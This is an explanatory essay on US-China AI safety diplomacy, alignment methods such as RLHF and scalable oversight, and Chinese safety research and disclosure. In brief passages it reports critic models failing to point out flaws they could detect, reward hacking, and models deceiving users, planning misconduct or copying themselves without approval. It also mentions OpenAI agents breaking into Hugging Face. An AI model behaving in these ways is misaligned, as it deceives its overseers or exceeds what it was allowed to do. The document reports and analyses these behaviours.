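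Even so, the summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

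People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, which is an obvious test case. If Washington would not have reported that incident, it would probably report little before the damage was public.

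Bessent came closer to Altman's request in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall short of an agreed standard, but it is a plausible step towards one.

Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ on what the leaders agreed about AI safety. Trump spoke there against global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the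 leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. There is no public list of the guardrails or measures.

The most definite claim came from Bessent, who said the day after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to other weapons, but it is not clear how far. In the same interview, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would cover far fewer decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule will work. The two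 leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Altman's own position

Altman later moved away from the approach he had taken in Beijing. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, he described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". He now wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead and then talk to China from a position of strength, rather than standards that every country would help write. He called for better security at American laboratories, more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports. He still mentioned the IAEA, but as one possible model among several, and wrote that setting international norms would mean keeping up a dialogue with China.

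By September 2026, Altman was asking for a deal between Trump and Xi. He told Fortune that they would share the Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree on "some shared standards and testing" (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He said an agreement would not be hard and could fit on one page. Each country feared that the other would get superintelligence first, he said, but neither should risk losing control of AI to win. Asked whether a ban on AI that continuously improves itself would be enough, he said probably not.

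His suggested terms covered both parts of the Beijing request: rules on development, testing and alignment that developers would have to meet "before anyone proceeds", and oversight by both countries or an international body to catch anyone who broke the rules or gained too much power. The rules might fit on a page, but the oversight terms would not, judging by nuclear practice, since the IAEA's model inspection agreement has 116 numbered paragraphs. A single page could still be useful as an instruction from the two presidents to their officials to work out the rest.

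Ten days after that interview, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). The two proposals are compatible, because a coalition can admit a rival or make a deal with it, and OpenAI had said in May that it wanted China in a US-led body. But a US-led process may not be as inclusive as the one Altman had described in Beijing. In July 2026, China founded its own alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If each country recruits members for its own organization, there may be two sets of standards.

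OpenAI asked for less in the short term. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries should report incidents to each other quickly, and said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed three steps. Governments would begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the third step, alerts.

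### Whether distrust will defeat a deal

The case against Altman's one-page document is that each government sees the other as a large part of the danger. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote that September that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. American agencies had just accused Chinese laboratories of extracting data from American models. Many in Beijing also suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Amodei gave them some reason to when he called for a global slowdown and tighter limits on China's access to chips at the same time. ChinaTechNews noted that China has perhaps a seventh of America's computing power. Any agreement that froze both countries where they stand would preserve that gap.

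American veterans of earlier talks also complain that Chinese delegates tend to repeat prepared points and lack the authority to negotiate. Seth Center, who led the American side in the earlier dialogue, said this "scripted" style does not work for something as new and changeable as AI. Chinese officials could fairly reply that they do not know whether to listen to Bessent, who offers to share testing methods, or to Trump, who says he wants no new guardrails.

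Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and this belief may do more harm to a deal than any of the accusations. Suppose a country that cheats gains *G* if it gets away with it and loses *L* if caught, and that inspectors catch it with probability *p*. Cheating leaves the country worse off on average only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheating. If the gain is 99 times the loss, they need to catch more than 99 per cent. A government that thinks the winner takes everything will not be satisfied with inspections that usually work, and even inspections of that kind do not yet exist for AI.

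Supporters of narrow agreements mostly accept this, and look for subjects on which neither side would gain much by cheating. Singer rejects both a grand bargain and any trade of chips for safety promises. He wants the two countries to start with how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise the "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to draw out sensitive data. Testing its own models better makes a country safer whether or not its rival is honest. It probably makes the rival safer too, because criminals can misuse a model from either country anywhere. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University would accept even less. She told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI threatens both countries, according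 to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Events since then slightly favour the narrow view. Just before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted that it would yield more than a statement of principles, and thought that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis" first. The alert channel and the dialogue go somewhat further than he expected, but the working group that the Americans wanted has not appeared. China may also have become easier to talk to. An adviser to its government said it might no longer insist on linking AI talks to chips, now that Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models.

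Cold War agreements offer some guidance on how far international rules for AI could go. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two countries could not agree on inspections. Limits on AI training face the same problem for now, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Alerts and shared testing methods, like the hotline, need no inspectors.

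## The request for Chinese work on alignment

Altman asked researchers to share what they learned about safety while respecting intellectual property, to invest more in alignment, and to bring China's talent to the problem. None of this required a treaty. Chinese scientists now publish several times as much safety research as they did in 2023, but some of them had started this work before he spoke, and Chinese companies still disclose little. OpenAI has published some safety work of the kind he asked for, but it has also made its best models harder to access from China.

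### The methods behind his example

Altman offered GPT-4 as an example of OpenAI's alignment work. The main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

To fix this, the developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

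P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that score well but that no person would like.

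In RLHF, the reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or safe. For example, someone who cannot spot the bug in a program will approve the program. If AI surpassed experts, as Altman forecast, hardly anyone could judge its work competently.

Scalable oversight, which he also mentioned, is an attempt to deal with this by having AI help the judges. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But the models did not point out some of the flaws they could detect, so a judge who relies on such a model may miss them.

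### Sharing safety without sharing capability

RLHF was an awkward example for someone proposing to share safety research with a rival, because it also makes products better. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many.

The gain was mostly in usefulness, though. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams before and after RLHF, and its average on the multiple-choice questions rose only from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. A company afraid of losing customers would therefore want to keep such a method secret, while a government worried about the weapons information in a Chinese model would have much less reason to. The basic method is already public anyway, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017.

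Newer alignment research also overlaps with capability research. Jan Leike, then joint head of OpenAI's alignment team, hoped to build AI systems that would do alignment research themselves. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the month after the talk, he divided their tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary engineering, such as running experiments and looking at the results. Developers also need this work to make systems more capable, so an AI system that could do it for a safety team could presumably do it for them too. The second was everything else that alignment requires, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

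There is a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accidents too, and the technology did not make them more powerful. Sheehan adds that no comparable technology existed for AI.

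Tests for dangerous behaviour probably come closest. A test that catches a model deceiving its users does not make the model cleverer, although a developer who trains against the test can make it unreliable. Chinese researchers have proposed this kind of sharing. In July 2024 the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers called on governments to fund risk-assessment tools as public goods and spread them through international networks. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new Chinese working group on AI safety in 2026 and suggested at its first meeting that countries explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

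Altman's condition about intellectual property could exclude a lot of useful material. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. That reasoning is also useful to safety researchers, who can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a more open rival whose reasoning was visible and whose weights were free to download.

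### What Chinese researchers did

Wen Gao, who has briefed the Politburo on AI, and Huang Tiejun of BAAI are two of China's most senior AI scientists. In 2021, two years before the talk, they helped write a paper on technical countermeasures to AGI risk. They warned that a system able to improve itself might far surpass human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They attributed the danger to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control.

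The paper is better as evidence of concern than as a research plan. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper treats consciousness as a goal in one place and a threat in another. The paper also recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and says that only emulating a whole human brain would work.

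*AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-hosted the forum Altman opened, describes more practical work by a Peking University group that had been releasing safety tools since May 2023. One was a modified form of RLHF called "safe RLHF", which scores helpfulness and harm separately and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Ordinary RLHF usually combines the two into a single score, so a very helpful answer can score well even if it is somewhat harmful. The group built its model, Beaver, on Meta's LLaMA and reported that it was safer than Alpaca, another LLaMA-based model. Concordia was unsure how promising the approach was.

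In July, researchers from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published a test of how well models follow human values in Chinese. They tried it on ChatGPT and nine Chinese models, and ChatGPT scored highest for safety. The test came out five weeks after Altman's talk, so they had almost certainly started work on it before he spoke.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) first brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together in October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England. The conveners were Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, who had shared a stage at the Beijing forum, along with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). In a paper that month, Yao also joined Bengio and Hinton in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research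 budgets on safety, a much more specific request than Altman's.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Venice that September, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to make developers show that their systems are safe before releasing them. These are serious statements by people whose governments listen to them, especially in China, where Sheehan says academics have more influence on AI policy than executives do. But the statements are mostly recommendations to governments and companies, and they have led to much less of the technical exchange that Altman described.

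The Chinese start-up Zhipu went beyond statements, at least on paper. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in Beijing, and in May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI also signed them. The companies promised to publish, by February 2025, the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. Zhipu had not done so by then. In January 2025 the US government had put it on the same trade blacklist as Huawei, saying that its work helped modernise China's military. Other Chinese companies had little reason to think that signing would win them much goodwill in Washington.

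Most of the research has come from elsewhere. Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the most productive groups, and in 2025 it tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities. The newsletter Import AI noted that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Zhou has also proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. This is a good slogan but hard to apply, because the two have no common unit and the angle depends on the scales chosen. His laboratory's SafeWork-R1 was meant as an example of building safety in from the start, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found no obvious fundamental difference from how other developers train their models.

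Huang has said that people should invest as much in responding to the risks as they do in their passion for development, but his own institute, BAAI, has done comparatively little safety research. The testing platform it presented at the 2023 conference had 84,433 questions and, according to Synced, was meant to measure accuracy, efficiency and robustness.

Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. In spring 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models and 11 key research groups. Its 2026 report counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, with 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Some of this increase must reflect the growth of AI research in general, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality. Nick Corvino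 wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers had "basically no money", and Chinese law makes it difficult for foreign charities to help them.

### What Chinese companies disclose

Company disclosure is the weakest part of the Chinese record. According to a widely repeated figure, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column from September, credits the figure to Concordia's annual report. Concordia published that report on 14 July, so the figure covers roughly the year to mid-2026.

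The figure of five companies in ten makes reporting look more common than it is, because a company counts if it reported results for even one release. The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases instead. It found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models (3.6 per cent) that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). These figures probably make the companies' record look worse than it is, since they include years when few developers anywhere published such tests. The companies may also have tested in private, but foreign researchers cannot learn from unpublished tests.

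Visitors to Shanghai's 2026 AI conference heard two explanations. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with regulators, who care mostly about political content. Several people there also blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. The restrictions probably play a part, but a laboratory short of chips still decides how many to use for tests. They also do not explain why companies keep quiet about the tests they do run.

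Poor safety practice is also found outside China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Chinese practice shows some signs of improvement. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

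### How much the talk had to do with it

Very little of this can be traced to Altman. Sheehan dates the change in Chinese attitudes to the release of ChatGPT, and mentions the June forum as one of several events in a busy half-year. Two weeks before the forum, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, publicly warned about losing control of advanced AI. Nobody has identified a Chinese research project that began because of the talk.

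OpenAI's research probably had more influence on Chinese alignment work than Altman's talk did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers Chinese papers on "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularised in July 2023 as the name of a new team. ChatGPT and OpenAI's publications may well have encouraged such work, and both would have reached China without the talk.

### What OpenAI did

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were to lead the team, and they gave themselves four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

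OpenAI was also slow to keep Altman's promise in Beijing to open-source more models, which Bloomberg reported as part of the company's safety efforts. The promise reportedly drew laughter, perhaps because OpenAI, despite its name, had not released the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The promise was not specific to China, since Altman and Sutskever had said much the same in Tel Aviv a few days earlier, adding that they would not open everything, according to Longport's *OpenAI founder and chief scientist share the stage* (2023).

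Access to OpenAI's models from China got worse for two years. Some Chinese developers had been connecting their products to the models through OpenAI's API. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would block this traffic from 9 July. Chinese companies, including Zhipu, quickly offered these developers deals to switch.

DeepSeek's R1 then changed OpenAI's position on openness. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman was asked about R1 on Reddit at the end of January 2025, he called it "a very good model" and said OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He also wrote that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, though not everyone there agreed.

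Six weeks later, OpenAI described DeepSeek very differently to the US government. In a March 2025 submission on AI policy, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled, compared it to Huawei, and warned that the Communist Party could force it to tamper with its models to cause harm. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI brought up China in the submission, including to argue that American companies should be spared "overly burdensome state laws". The warning about tampering is reasonable, since Chinese companies cannot easily refuse the state. But OpenAI was now using China to argue for fewer American rules, although Altman had presented it in his Beijing talk as a reason for common rules.

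In August 2025, 26 months after the promise, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use them, including in China. Altman told CNBC that Chinese competition was a large factor, though not the only one, because otherwise the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. That competition therefore did more to bring about the release than anything he had said to Chinese developers. Many Chinese open models were available by then, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models had become central to China's industry after ChatGPT.

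OpenAI also did some of the sharing he had called for. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. They concluded that the retrained model would add little to what existing open models could already do, and they published their method. Any Chinese laboratory can run the same test before releasing an open-weight model.

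Relations have since got worse over distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

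The Chinese defence is partly right. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and American companies use it on their own models. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its answers to build a competitor, and a developer in China has to get around the block to collect them. Distilling OpenAI's models this way falls well short of the respect for intellectual property that Altman had made a condition of sharing.

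The dispute also makes cross-border safety research harder. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for deception would send it many thousands of prompts and record the answers. A laboratory copying the model would do much the same, and OpenAI's block is meant to stop both.
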